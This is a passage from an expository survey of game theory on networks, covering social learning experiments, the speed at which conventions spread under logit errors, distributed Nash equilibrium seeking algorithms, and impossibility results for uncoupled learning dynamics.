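Large rings are egalitarian, but large stars and complete graphs are not, because some players watch everybody. The theorem doesn't imply that learning fails there. Mossel and colleagues construct two examples in which it does fail. One has another royal family, in which the public watches the whole family, while only one family member watches a single member of the public. With some fixed probability, the whole family's first choices are wrong, and the public ignores its own signals after seeing them.

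In the other example, a "mad king" watches a huge population who see only him. He also learns from a small court and, through a regent, from a larger bureaucracy. He threatens to play the same action for ever if any of the people departs from action 0 in the first two rounds. They comply because they want to learn from his later, well-informed choices, so he never learns their signals. If the court and the bureaucracy mislead him, everybody is wrong, no matter how many people there are. Players who cared only about the present would follow their own signals, and on this network would very probably learn the truth. One weakness of the example is that the king may have no reason to carry out his threat, and Mossel and colleagues couldn't settle whether he has one.

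### Villagers and students

The Bayesian models assume that people can do very demanding reasoning, and Mossel and colleagues offer theirs as a benchmark, not a prediction. *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri, 2020) tested both kinds of learning on 665 people in Indian villages and 350 students at ITAM, a Mexican university. Each participant received a private signal about which of two states was true and guessed the state. In each later round, participants saw their network neighbours' previous guesses and guessed again.

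Chandrasekhar and colleagues assumed that participants were of two types. Averagers follow the majority of their neighbours' last guesses, while Bayesians reason correctly but don't know which of the others are Bayesian. The best fit to the guesses had 10 per cent Bayesians among the villagers and 50 per cent among the students, so neither model alone describes the students.

Averagers who can only say yes or no may get stuck on a wrong answer, unlike people with finely graded opinions. A graded opinion can shift a little whenever neighbours disagree, but a yes-or-no opinion changes only when enough of them do. Suppose four friends, all linked to one another and each with one link outside, start with the wrong guess. Each sees three wrong guesses and at most one right one, so none of them ever changes. Cohesive groups like this also stop an action from spreading in Morris's model of contagion.

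What people can tell each other may also affect how well they reason. Golub and Jackson report an experiment by Mobius, Phan and Szeidl in which people could say where a piece of information came from as well as what it was, which let them avoid much of the double counting that makes averagers naive.

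## Which networks coordinate quickly: the dispute over speed, 2010 to 2020

Ellison's players left a bad convention quickly on a ring, where each had few neighbours. Players on a random network with four links each have as few neighbours as on a square grid, but theorems that economists and computer scientists proved between 2010 and 2020 seem to conflict over whether they also switch quickly. In one line of work, the wait on such a network grows exponentially with the population. In another, a good enough innovation takes hold within a few dozen revisions per player on any network.

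### The barrier between two conventions

Montanari and Saberi (2010), in *The spread of innovations in social networks*, studied players who revise their choices at random moments and follow the logit rule, under which costly errors are rarer than cheap ones. In the standards game, B is the risk-dominant standard and its critical share q* is 5/12. Let h = 1 − 2q*, which is 1/6 here. A firm with d neighbours works out

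K = h × d + (neighbours on B) − (neighbours on A)

and chooses B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2βK)). B is the best response when K is positive, and a larger β means fewer errors.

Every state of the network has an energy, which is a potential with its sign reversed. If S is the set of firms on B, the energy is twice the following height, measured from the state in which everybody is on A:

height(S) = (links between S and the other firms) − h × (sum of the degrees of the firms in S).

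Firms move downhill when they best respond and uphill only by error. The lowest point is the state where every firm uses B, so when errors are rare the firms spend nearly all their time there. But to reach it from A they must first go uphill, because the first firms to switch create links between firms on different standards.

From any starting point, the firms still on A can switch to B one after another in different orders, and each order reaches some greatest height on the way. The best order is the one whose greatest height is lowest. The barrier Γ is the greatest height under the best order, from the starting point where that height is largest. Montanari and Saberi call this kind of quantity a tilted cutwidth. They proved that, as errors become rare, the typical wait until everybody is on B grows like e^(2βΓ), and that the easiest route never requires a firm to switch back from B to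 A.

On the ring, the first firm to switch creates two mixed links and has two neighbours, so the height is 2 − 2/6 = 5/3. When a neighbour follows, there are still two mixed links and the height falls to 4/3. Each further switch lowers it by another 1/3, so the barrier is 5/3 however long the ring is.

On the complete graph with six firms, the heights after one, two, three and four switches are 4.17, 6.33, 6.5 and 4.67, so the barrier is 6.5. On the star, the hub could switch first, at a height of 4.17, but the route is easier if two leaves err first. The hub is then nearly indifferent, because two of its five neighbours are on B, and the height never exceeds 1.83.

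| Graph | Barrier with 6 firms | Barrier with 100 firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Square grid with joined edges | | 7.33 |
| Star | 1.83 | 34.7 |
| Complete | 6.5 | 1,743 |

If a firm on the ring errs once in 100 revisions when both its neighbours are on A, e^(2βΓ) is 100 for the ring, about 160 for the star of six and about 63 million for the complete graph of six. These figures are only a rough guide to the wait, because the formula omits factors that may depend on the number of firms, though they matter less as errors become rare.

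When everybody erred equally often, one mistake by the hub of a star was enough to move everyone. Under the logit rule, a hub with 99 neighbours on A has so much to lose that it practically never makes that mistake, and about 40 leaves have to err before it will move.

### Few neighbours are not enough

Montanari and Saberi worked out how the barrier grows with the number of players n for several families of networks. In their small-world networks, players sit on a d-dimensional grid and each also has k long links. The chance that a long link goes to a particular player at distance s is proportional to s^(−r), so many links reach far when r is small.

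| Network | Barrier as n grows |
|---|---|
| Ring, grid, or any network whose links all span short distances in a space of fixed dimension | stays below a constant |
| Small world with mostly short links (r at least d) | at least of order log n / log log n |
| Small world with many far-reaching links (r below d) | at least proportional to n |
| Random network in which everybody has the same number of neighbours, three or more | at least proportional to n |
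| Preferential attachment, at least two links per newcomer | at least proportional to n |

The last three rows assume that B's advantage h is small enough.

The difference comes from how many links a group has to the outside. On a square grid, a 3 × 3 block of firms on B has 12 outside links, and a 6 × 6 block has 24. The area grows faster than the edge, so the advantage of B, which grows with the area, eventually outweighs the effect of the outside links. In the standards game, the height is 6 for the smaller block and 0 for the larger one. Once errors have produced a large enough block, it can grow on its own, and the size required doesn't depend on the size of the grid.

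Random networks in which everybody has three or more links are expanders, so each new adopter raises the barrier to switching by about as much as the last until a fixed share of the population has switched. Although players have few neighbours, errors in one place do little to reinforce each other. Expanders are good for averaging opinions because news reaches everybody quickly, but the same property slows coordination.

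A sparse expander can be fast if B is attractive enough. In Montanari and Saberi's *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models* (2008), the barrier for random networks with k neighbours per player grows in proportion to n if h × k is less than k − 2. Since h = 1 − 2q*, this means that q* is greater than 1/k, so one adopter among a player's k neighbours isn't enough to persuade her. With four neighbours and q* = 5/12, one adopter isn't enough on the grid or the random network, so Morris's contagion without mistakes fails on both. Rare mistakes let B spread quickly on the grid but not on the random network.

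These results are also the opposite of the pattern in epidemics. Long links and well-connected people help a disease spread because one contact is enough to pass it on. A convention spreads only when a person has several adopters around them, and long links scatter those adopters. In Montanari and Saberi's simulations with 1,000 players on a ring and three long links each, the wait rose steeply as far-reaching links became more common, even though errors were not especially rare.

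### A limit that holds on every network

Kreindler and Young (2012), in *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, keep the logit rule but don't let errors vanish. In the simplest version of their game, two neighbours who both use the old technology each get 1, two who both use the new one each get 1 + α, where α is the payoff gain, and neighbours who differ get nothing. The threshold q* is then 1/(2 + α). The standards game is equivalent to a gain of 40 per cent, because B saves 0.7 when the neighbour uses B, which is 1.4 times the 0.5 that A saves when the neighbour uses A.

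A player who revises when a share x of her neighbours has adopted chooses the innovation with probability

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(β(1 − (2 + α)x))).

The initial error rate, f(0), is the probability that a player adopts when none of her neighbours has. With an error rate of 5 per cent and a gain of 150 per cent, a player adopts with probability 0.05 if no neighbour has adopted, 0.41 if a quarter have and 0.90 if half have.

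The network determines how adopters are spread among players' neighbourhoods, and Kreindler and Young's argument allows for the worst possible spread. On a regular network, where everybody has the same number of neighbours, it runs as follows:

1. Each adopter appears in the same number of neighbourhoods. The share of adopters in a neighbourhood, averaged over all players, is therefore equal to the share of adopters in the population.
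2. The chance that a randomly chosen reviser adopts is the average of f over all neighbourhoods. This average is lowest when some players see too few adopters to be persuaded and others see far more than they need.
3. To find the lowest possible average, draw the highest curve that lies on or below f and never bends downwards. This is the lower convex envelope of f. In the example, it follows f up to x = 0.08 and then runs in a straight line to f(1).
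4. At x = 1/2 the envelope is 0.514. The worst case has 46 per cent of players surrounded entirely by adopters, while the others see about 8 per cent. Even then, revisers adopt slightly more often than half the time.
5. The gap between the envelope and x is smallest at x = 1/2, if we look only at shares up to one half. Call this gap μ, here about 0.0145. Until half the population has adopted, the share of adopters therefore rises by at least μ on average each time every player has had one revision.
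6. Since the share can't exceed 1, the expected wait until half have adopted is at most 1/μ, or about 69 revisions per player.

If the error rate is at least 5 per cent and the gain is above 83 per cent, μ is positive, and the expected wait has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the network's size or shape. With a gain of at least 150 per cent, the bound is under 80 revisions. For regular networks, Kreindler and Young proved a tighter bound of 0.42/μ, which is 29 revisions in the example.

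The same argument works on irregular networks if each adopter counts in proportion to her number of links. This weighting can make adoption look more widespread than it is. On a star, the hub has half of all link ends, so the weighted share of adopters reaches one half when only the hub has adopted.

The result doesn't depend on the logit formula. It also holds if players make no mistakes but their payoffs vary in ways an observer can't see, for example because of a normally distributed shock. The error rate is then the share of people who would adopt even if nobody they deal with had.

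### Changing networks and rival innovations

Links in real networks form and break, and influence often runs one way. Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, proved an upper bound on the expected time adoption takes. The bound covers such networks and counts every adopter equally.

They replace the curve f with a straight line below it that meets f at x = 1 and starts as high as possible at x = 0. A player who followed the line would adopt less often, so the wait under the line is at least as long as under f. With a small probability s, a player following the line chooses at random, picking the innovation with probability p. Otherwise, the player copies a randomly chosen neighbour. In the example, s is 3 per cent and p is 98 per cent.

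Each player's current choice then traces back, through a chain of copying, to either a coin toss or the starting state. After t revisions per player, the expected share of choices that trace back to a coin toss is 1 − e^(−st), which is 95 per cent after 100 revisions. This share is the same on every network, because a copier is equally likely to inherit a coin toss no matter whom she copies.

Most tosses favour the innovation, but a single toss may lie behind thousands of choices if many people copy the same person, and that toss may go the wrong way. Arieli and colleagues use an inequality from probability theory to show that, however unequal the influence, the innovation does at least as well as its average with probability 0.14p or more. If it fails, the process starts afresh, and on average it needs about seven attempts. The expected wait until a share q of the population has adopted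 is then at most

(7.2 / (s × p)) × (1 + ln(p / (p − q)))

for any q below p. For an error rate of 5 per cent, a gain of 150 per cent and a target of one half, the different limits compare as follows:

| Networks covered | How adopters count | Revisions per player, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Very large regular networks | by heads | 24 |
| Regular networks | by heads | 29 |
| All networks with two-way links | by links | 69 |
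| All networks, including one-way and changing links | by heads | 417 |

The last figure is the price of knowing nothing about the network. Actual waits may be much shorter.

Arieli and colleagues prove that when several innovations compete and errors are logit or normally distributed, the best innovation is hardest to adopt if everyone who doesn't use it uses the second-best. The limit for two technologies therefore applies to any number.

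Their method fails if the straight line would have to start below zero, which happens when the gain is small or errors are rare, and the network then matters again. With the standards game's gain of 40 per cent and an error rate of 5 per cent, adoption in a large complete graph stalls at about 9 per cent. It can go further only if it jumps by chance to about 29 per cent, which becomes exponentially less likely as the population grows. On a large star with the same numbers, the hub adopts by mistake after about 20 revisions on average and the leaves follow, so the expected wait for half the population to adopt is at most about 42 revisions. But the innovation doesn't last on the star, because the hub goes back to the old standard about once in 55 revisions and the leaves follow it again. On a large regular network, an innovation that has spread lasts far longer, provided that the straight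 line starts above zero.

### Vanishing errors and fixed errors

Both sets of theorems can be right about the same random network because they make different assumptions about errors. Montanari and Saberi take a fixed network and let the error rate fall towards zero. Kreindler and Young fix the error rate and let the network be as large as it likes. Their guarantee requires a gain that grows quickly as errors become rarer:

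| Initial error rate | Gain needed for a limit on every network |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | about 29 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 83 per cent |
| 1 per cent | about 615 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | about 5,100 per cent |

For any fixed gain, the guarantee therefore disappears once the error rate is low enough. If players never err, adoption is guaranteed to spread only when one adopting neighbour is enough to persuade a player to adopt, and on a network where people may have hundreds of neighbours, that requires an enormous gain.

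The two approaches also measure different things, one the time until everybody has switched and the other the time until half the population has. This explains only part of the disagreement. Montanari and Saberi's results for grids, random networks and small worlds with many far-reaching links don't change if a small share of the players may hold out. Only their result for small worlds with mostly short links changes, because there the delay comes from tight clusters of about log n players that switch last.

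A third difference is how often well-connected players err. In Kreindler and Young's model, a player's chance of erring depends on the share of her neighbours who have adopted, so a hub errs as often as a leaf. Montanari and Saberi make it depend on the total payoff at stake, so a hub rarely errs. A star network therefore coordinates quickly in the first model and slowly in the second. Arieli and colleagues cite laboratory evidence from Mäs and Nax that people depart from their best response less often when doing so loses them more. This evidence fits both models if all players have the same number of neighbours.

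Which theory applies therefore depends on the gain and on how often people try something that none of their contacts uses. Kreindler and Young give the example of a communication technology that is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and one in ten would try it without any contact using it, it becomes widespread in less than seven months on any network. If a keyboard layout is only slightly better and almost nobody tries it alone, the shape of the network can determine whether it takes years to spread or never does. The six firms' standard B falls between these cases. If firms err 10 per cent of the time, half of any regular network adopts B within about 47 revisions on average. If they err 5 per cent of the time, the speed of adoption depends on who is linked to whom.

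### Starting without a convention

All these waiting times assume that everybody starts on the old convention. If people start with different choices, the question is how soon they agree on any convention. *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025) reports that the average time to reach an equilibrium in coordination games rises with clustering and with the average distance between players, and falls when some players have many more links than others. In anti-coordination games, where players want to differ from their neighbours, all three effects reverse. So the clustered networks that help an innovation displace an old convention may be slow to settle on a convention when people start with different choices.

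The first convention a network reaches may also be a poor one. Becker (2020), in *The Network Dynamics of Social and Technological Conventions*, simulated 1,000 players who each began with a different option, some better than others. The players mostly best-responded to their neighbours and could not return to an option once nobody used it, so the first convention was final. Regular lattices, in which linked players share many neighbours, settled on the best option in more than 99 per cent of runs. Random networks averaging 20 links per player did so in about 70 per cent of runs when every player had the same number of links, but in only about 15 per cent when a few players had most of the links.

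The networks with strong hubs agreed fastest but made poor choices. Speed alone doesn't explain those choices, because Becker found that networks with many links and no hubs were both fast and good at finding the best option. So many players see a hub's initial choice that the group can settle on it even when other options have higher payoffs.

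## Equilibrium seeking when players hear only their neighbours: the algorithms of control theory, 2012 to 2026

When firms choose a standard, each one's payoff depends only on the neighbours it can see. Under partial-decision information, a player's payoff also depends on players it cannot see, such as competitors in the same market, or other households on the same power grid if the price of electricity rises with total demand. Control engineers have designed rules that let such players reach a Nash equilibrium by exchanging messages with their neighbours.

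Suppose six firms sell similar products, and firm i earns

x_i − ½x_i² − 0.1 x_i Σ_{j≠i} x_j

from selling an amount x_i. This is the game of substitutes on a complete interaction graph with δ = 0.1, and in its only equilibrium every firm sells 2/3. If firm i knew all the others' sales, it could work out its slope, the rate at which its payoff rises with its own sales:

1 − x_i − 0.1 Σ_{j≠i} x_j.

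A firm that knew the slope of its payoff could sell more while the slope is positive and less while it is negative. But each firm knows only its own payoff function and hears only from its neighbours on a communication graph, which may be a ring, a star or a complete graph.

### Keeping an estimate of everyone

In the standard method, every firm keeps its own estimate of what each of the others sells. Gadjov and Pavel (2017), in *A Passivity-Based Approach to Nash Equilibrium Seeking over Networks*, give a version in continuous time. Let y_ij be firm i's estimate of firm j's sales, with y_ii = x_i, and let c_ik be 1 if firms i and k can talk and 0 if they can't. At every moment, each firm does the following:

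1. It sends its whole list of estimates, including its own sales, to its neighbours.
2. It moves its estimate of each other firm towards its neighbours' estimates: dy_ij/dt = Σ_k c_ik (y_kj − y_ij).
3. It changes its own sales in the direction of its slope, which it works out from its estimates because it doesn't know the true figures. It also moves its sales towards what its neighbours believe them to be:

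dx_i/dt = (1 − x_i − 0.1 Σ_{j≠i} y_ij) + Σ_k c_ik (y_ki − x_i).

The last term looks odd, since firm i knows its own sales better than anybody else. Gadjov and Pavel added it because their proof requires it when firms learn about each other at the same speed as they adjust their sales.

If the process comes to rest, it rests at the Nash equilibrium. Each link pulls the two figures at its ends towards each other by equal amounts, so when the changes in all six firms' figures for firm i's sales are added up, these pulls cancel and only firm i's slope remains. At rest the sum is zero, so the slope is zero too. The pulls between neighbours must then also vanish, which happens only when neighbours agree. On a connected graph, all six lists are then the same and correct, and no firm can gain by changing its sales.

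### How much connection is enough

Whether the process converges depends on the payoffs and the graph. Let F(x) be the list of slopes with the signs reversed. Gadjov and Pavel require F to be strongly monotone, the condition that also guaranteed a unique equilibrium on known networks. A larger constant in that condition, μ, guarantees faster convergence to equilibrium when the firms' information is correct. A second constant, θ, limits how much the slopes can change for a given change in sales or estimates, and therefore how much wrong estimates can distort the firms' adjustments.

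Let d be the distance between the firms' average estimates and the equilibrium, and let e measure how far their individual estimates scatter around that average. Gadjov and Pavel show that half the total squared error falls at a rate of at least

μd² − 2θde + (λ₂ − θ)e²,

where λ₂ is the algebraic connectivity of the communication graph. The first term is the pull of the game, the second is the harm from wrong estimates, and the third is the effect of talking. The expression is positive for all d and e that aren't both zero if

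λ₂ > θ²/μ + θ.

A game in which firms react strongly to each other therefore needs a better-connected graph. For the six firms, μ is 0.9 and θ is 1.5, so the algebraic connectivity must exceed 2.25/0.9 + 1.5 = 4. The complete graph meets this condition with a connectivity of 6, but the ring and the star, each with a connectivity of 1, do not.

Firms can fail this test and still reach equilibrium. The equations for this game are linear, so their eigenvalues give the exact speed. The table shows how long the error takes to shrink a hundredfold. One unit of time is how long a lone firm takes to close 63 per cent of the gap to its best response.

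| Communication graph | Algebraic connectivity | Guaranteed by the bound of 4? | Time to cut the error a hundredfold | The same if all talk is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1 | no | 49 | 32 |
| Star | 1 | no | 58 | 33 |
| Complete | 6 | yes | 35 | 31 |

The firms reach equilibrium on all three graphs. The bound is a worst-case guarantee for all games with the same μ and θ, and this game is easier than the worst case.

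Even the complete graph is slow. Firms that could see everyone's sales and followed their slopes would need only about 5 units of time. Each firm's sales are represented by six figures, its own and the other firms' five estimates, and the slope directly moves only the firm's own figure. The correction term ties that figure to the five estimates, so all six move at about a sixth of the speed. More communication on every link brings the three graphs' times closer together but can't remove this slowdown.

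Faster communication relaxes the condition. If firms exchange estimates 1/ε times as fast as they follow their slopes, the algebraic connectivity has to exceed only ε(θ²/μ + θ), so on the ring or the star, communicating more than four times as fast guarantees convergence. Gadjov and Pavel also analyse a version in which only the estimates of other firms speed up, while the correction to a firm's own sales is unchanged. When the estimates are fast enough, sales follow nearly the same path as with full information, so the drag disappears.

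All firms have to use the same ε, and choosing it requires knowing μ, θ and the communication graph. De Persis and Grammatico (2018), in *Distributed averaging integral Nash equilibrium seeking on networks*, avoid this by letting the firms tune the weights on their links while the process runs. They guarantee convergence without a bound on the algebraic connectivity and without a common speed-up.

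Computers work in rounds, so the size of each step matters. In the algorithm of Bianchi and Grammatico, each player first averages its neighbours' lists with its own, then takes a step of size α along its slope at that average. If α is small enough, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by at least a fixed factor in every round, because the averaging can correct the disagreement that the last step caused.

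Some players know their own costs only from samples, such as past days of demand. In *Random Reshuffling-Based Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each player uses every sample once per pass, in a fresh random order each time. With a constant step size α, the players get only near the equilibrium. The remaining mean squared error is at most of order α², so halving the step cuts this bound to a quarter. If the steps shrink at a suitable rate, the players converge to the exact equilibrium, but their progress slows as the steps get smaller.

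### When only the total matters

A firm in this market doesn't need to know who sells what, only how much all of them sell. Games with this property are aggregative games. Koshal, Nedić and Shanbhag (2016), in *Distributed Algorithms for Aggregative Games on Graphs*, replace the list of estimates with a single number v_i, firm i's estimate of average sales. It starts at the firm's own sales, and each round has three steps:

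1. Average the neighbours' estimates with one's own: v̂_i = Σ_j w_ij v_j.
2. Take a step along the slope, using 6v̂_i as the estimate of total sales: x_i′ = x_i + α × slope_i.
3. Add the change in one's own sales to the estimate: v_i′ = v̂_i + x_i′ − x_i.

If the weights that each firm gives add up to 1, and so do the weights that others give it, averaging doesn't change the sum of the estimates. The third step then changes that sum by exactly as much as total sales change, so the average of the six estimates always equals true average sales, even when every estimate is wrong.

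Suppose the firms are on the ring, firm 1 sells 1, the others sell nothing, all weights are 1/3 and α is 0.5. After averaging, firms 1, 2 and 6 each estimate average sales at 1/3, and so total sales at 2, while firms 3, 4 and 5 estimate both at 0. Total sales are actually 1. Firm 1 cuts its sales to 0.95, firms 2 and 6 raise theirs to 0.4, and the other three raise theirs to 0.5. The new estimates of average sales are 0.28 for firm 1, 0.73 for firms 2 and 6, and 0.5 for the rest. These estimates average 0.54, which is also the true average of the new sales.

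The next table uses the same step on all three graphs. Each firm gives every neighbour a weight of 1/(d + 1), where d is the largest degree in the graph, and keeps the remaining weight for itself. Each neighbour's weight is therefore 1/3 on the ring and 1/6 on the other two graphs.

| Communication graph | Rounds to cut the error a hundredfold | Numbers sent per round | Numbers sent in all |
|---|---|---|---|
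| Ring | 22 | 12 | 264 |
| Star | 45 | 10 | 450 |
| Complete | 8 | 30 | 240 |

The complete graph is the fastest, but it needs almost as many messages in total as the ring. The star is the slowest and needs the most messages. It was faster than the ring when players averaged their opinions, but there each leaf gave the hub half of its weight, so the hub's opinion counted for half of the final result. Here everybody's sales have to count equally, so each leaf can give the hub only 1/6 of its weight.

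If all firms start with the same sales, every estimate is correct from the first round on, so the graph makes no difference. The graph affects only how differences between firms even out.

Koshal and colleagues prove convergence with steps that shrink over time, under a condition slightly weaker than strong monotonicity. They also give error bounds for constant steps. In the example, the constant step still leads to the exact equilibrium, because the firms stop changing their sales and estimates only when every slope is zero and every estimate is correct. In a second version of their algorithm, one random pair of neighbours at a time exchanges estimates and updates, so the firms don't need a common clock.

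### One-way links and links that come and go

A radio with a strong transmitter may reach a weaker one that can't answer. When links are one-way, a player can choose how to weight the messages it receives, but it may not know who receives its own. It can therefore make the weights it assigns add up to 1, but it can't ensure that the weights others assign to its messages also add up to 1.

Players then differ in influence, as in the averaging of opinions, and in an aggregative game this makes their estimates wrong. Two-way links with badly chosen weights have the same effect. Suppose the firms on the star use the weights from the opinion example, so that the hub has an influence of 1/2 and each leaf 1/10. If the hub sells 1 and the leaves nothing, and sales then stay fixed, all six firms eventually estimate average sales at 1/2 instead of the true 1/6.

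*Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by having each player divide its own contribution by its influence before adding it to its estimate. The hub's influence is 1/2, so its sales of 1 go in as 2, and the averaging multiplies them by 1/2 to give 1, the true total. Players don't know their influence at the start, but they can learn it by passing a second set of numbers along the same links and averaging those too.

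When players estimate the whole list of actions, unequal influence doesn't move the resting point, but it makes some players' actions adjust much faster than others', which can prevent convergence. Bianchi and Grammatico therefore divide each player's step by its influence. On the star, the leaves, which have less influence, then take steps five times as large as the hub's. Players who have to learn their influence as they go still converge if the step is small enough. Because it is hard for them to work out how small, Bianchi and Grammatico also give a version with shrinking steps.

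Links that come and go are less of a problem. Koshal and colleagues require only that, for some number Q, the links active in any Q consecutive rounds together form a connected graph. On the ring, firms 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6 could talk in odd rounds, and firms 2 and 3, 4 and 5, and 6 and 1 in even rounds. The graph is not connected in any single round, but two consecutive rounds use every link in the ring, so information still reaches every firm and the guarantee holds with Q = 2.

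### Old news

Messages take time, and some players may delay theirs on purpose, as a buyer in a negotiation may prefer to reveal only an earlier position. *Seeking Nash Equilibrium in Non-cooperative Quadratic Games Under Delayed Information Exchange* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) studies games with quadratic payoffs in which all information reaches neighbours τ rounds late. Each player best-responds to its estimates of the others' actions. To update its estimate of player j's action, it adds ξ times the sum of the differences between its neighbours' old estimates and its own old estimate. If j is a neighbour, the sum also includes the difference between j's actual old action and the player's old estimate of it.

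With a delay of one round, they prove that players reach the equilibrium at an exponential rate if

ξ < 1 / (largest degree + 1).

The limit on ξ is 1/3 on a ring of any size, but 1/n on the star and the complete graph with n players, because players add up the gaps. Each neighbour contributes one gap, and a neighbour who is the subject of the estimate contributes a second. Each estimate concerns only one player, so a player with two neighbours adds at most three gaps and one with five adds at most six. With ξ above 1/6, a player with five neighbours could correct its estimate by more than the whole average gap and overshoot.

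A larger guaranteed step doesn't mean faster learning. The next table shows how long the estimates would take to become correct on the six-player graphs with a delay of one round, if all players' actions stayed fixed and ξ were just under its guaranteed limit.

| Communication graph | Guaranteed to work for ξ below | Certain to fail for ξ above | Rounds to cut the error in the estimates a hundredfold |
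|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1/3 | 1.29 | 54 |
| Star | 1/6 | 1.54 | 187 |
| Complete | 1/6 | 0.51 | 32 |

On the complete graph, players take steps half as large as on the ring and still learn faster, because each of them hears directly from everyone else. On the star, players take small steps, as on a dense graph, but the leaves hear about one another only through the hub, so their news is indirect, as on a sparse graph.

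The steps that are guaranteed to work are much smaller than those that are certain to fail. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, the largest step that worked barely changed on the ring, from 0.47 with 5 players to 0.46 with 50, but fell from 0.37 to 0.04 on the complete graph. So in a large dense network, a player who doesn't know how many neighbours the others have can easily choose too large a step.

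Longer delays require smaller steps. In an example with five players, one linked to all the others and those four linked in a ring, a step of 0.08 worked with delays of one and three rounds. With a delay of four rounds, the players' actions swung further and further from the equilibrium. A player who corrects a gap it saw four rounds ago may already have closed it, and then overshoots.

### Memory, messages and lies

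Estimating everybody's actions takes a lot of memory and communication in large networks. With 1,000 players who each choose one number, every player stores 1,000 numbers and sends all of them to each neighbour in every round, while in an aggregative game one number is enough. The proofs also require small steps, which increase the number of rounds and therefore the total communication.

Players can save rounds of calculation by talking several times before each step, as in Guo and colleagues' method, but this adds messages. Bianchi, Belgioioso and Grammatico (2020), in *Fast generalized Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information*, instead let each player solve a small problem in every round to find the action that is best given its estimates, with a penalty for moving far from its last action or from what its neighbours believe that action to be. This needs only one exchange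 per round and permits much larger steps, and the limit on step size doesn't shrink to zero as the number of players grows. In their simulations, the method needed fewer rounds and less total computation than methods that follow the slope, even though each round took more work.

All of these methods assume that players report truthfully, but in a market a firm may gain by lying. Suppose firm 1 tells everybody that it sells 3. The other five believe it and cut their sales from 0.67 to 0.5. Firm 1's best response is to sell 0.75, which earns it 0.28 instead of 0.22. The others each earn 0.24 rather than the 0.125 they expected, so they can tell that some report was false.

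Players can't tell which of their neighbours are lying, as Gadjov and Pavel (2021) point out in *Resilient Nash Equilibrium Seeking in the Partial Information Setting*. They add an observation graph, which shows whose actions each player can see directly, as a drone can measure the positions of nearby drones. To estimate an action it can't see, a player discards the D highest reports above its own estimate and the D lowest below it, then averages the rest. If at most D of its neighbours lie, any false report that remains falls between the player's own estimate and a truthful report, so it can do little harm.

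This protection requires every truthful player to have at least 2D + 1 neighbours, so guarding against even one liar takes three. Players on the ring have two and the leaves of the star have one, so of the three graphs only the complete graph qualifies. Even there, at least two other firms must see each firm's sales directly. The proof also assumes that liars receive reliable information and keep adjusting their actions by the same rule as everyone else.

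Guo and colleagues allow malicious players to send arbitrary numbers. Their players don't see each other's actions, but they receive a signal of whether each neighbour is trustworthy, for example from the physical properties of its radio transmissions. The signal can be wrong in any one round, but it is right on average, so players who add up the signals over time can eventually tell which neighbours to ignore.

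A firm can also depart from the rule without lying. Gadjov and Pavel's first method lets neighbours' outdated beliefs hold back a firm's sales, and a firm interested only in profit would drop the term that does this. If all firms did so, the proof would no longer apply when they talk and adjust at the same speed. At the equilibrium, no firm gains by changing only its own sales, but before then the rule may require a firm to do something other than what is best according to its estimates.

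Koshal and colleagues give two reasons for studying such simple steps. An engineer who programs every device on a network can prescribe the rule, and players may find a full best response too hard to compute. Neither reason explains why a firm that can compute its best response, and is free to choose, would follow the rule.

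## Reinforcement learners on networks, 2018 to 2026: sparse links and stable learning

Unlike a firm that follows the slope of its payoff, a reinforcement learner doesn't need to know its payoff function. It tries actions, records what they earn, and chooses the better ones more often. When several such learners play the same game, each one's rewards change as the others learn, and their strategies may never converge.

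### Games that defeat learning rules

Three players who each want to differ from the next one round a ring have a single equilibrium, in which all toss a fair coin. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, used this game to prove that no uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Under an uncoupled rule, a player may respond to everybody's current strategies and to its own payoffs, but not to the payoffs of the others. The argument has four steps:

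1. In equilibrium, player 1's probability must keep player 3, who wants to differ from player 1, indifferent. It therefore depends on player 3's payoffs. If one of player 3's two ways of differing pays 1.5 instead of 1, player 1's equilibrium probability moves from 0.5 to 0.6, while the other two still toss fair coins.
2. A rule that finds this equilibrium must let player 1 rest at 0.6 in the changed game. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so it also rests at 0.6 in the original game when the others toss fair coins.
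3. The same goes for any probability near 0.5, and for each player. Near the equilibrium, nobody corrects their own deviation directly.
4. For a smooth rule, the rates at which small disturbances grow or fade then add up to zero. They can't all fade, so the equilibrium is unstable.

The proof doesn't assume that players try to earn more. They fail because they lack information about each other's payoffs.

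*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) presents a game in which no deterministic rule leads players to equilibrium from every starting point, even if they can use everybody's payoffs. The game has two players with three actions each, and its equilibria form a closed loop. A rubber band lying on that loop could shrink to a point within the space of all strategies, because that space has no holes. Suppose a rule steadily carried every strategy into a thin tube around the loop. It would carry each stage of the shrinking band into the tube too, but leave the band's starting position unchanged, because players don't leave an equilibrium. The band would then shrink to a point inside the tube, which is impossible.

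This theorem depends on the unusual game used to prove it. In almost all games the equilibria are isolated points, and a rule that heads straight for one of them works, though somebody has to compute that equilibrium first. Biggar and colleagues point out that the theorem also depends on a strict definition of convergence, under which all connected equilibria count as equally close to the goal.

Memory and randomness can also help players reach equilibrium. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that uncoupled players who move partly at random and recall the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium, in which no player randomises, whenever the game has one. According to *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), a simple rule also does this in all but an exponentially small share of such games when there are many players. *Higher-Order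 Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) shows that learners with additional internal variables can also reach mixed equilibria, in which players randomise.

### More players, more chaos

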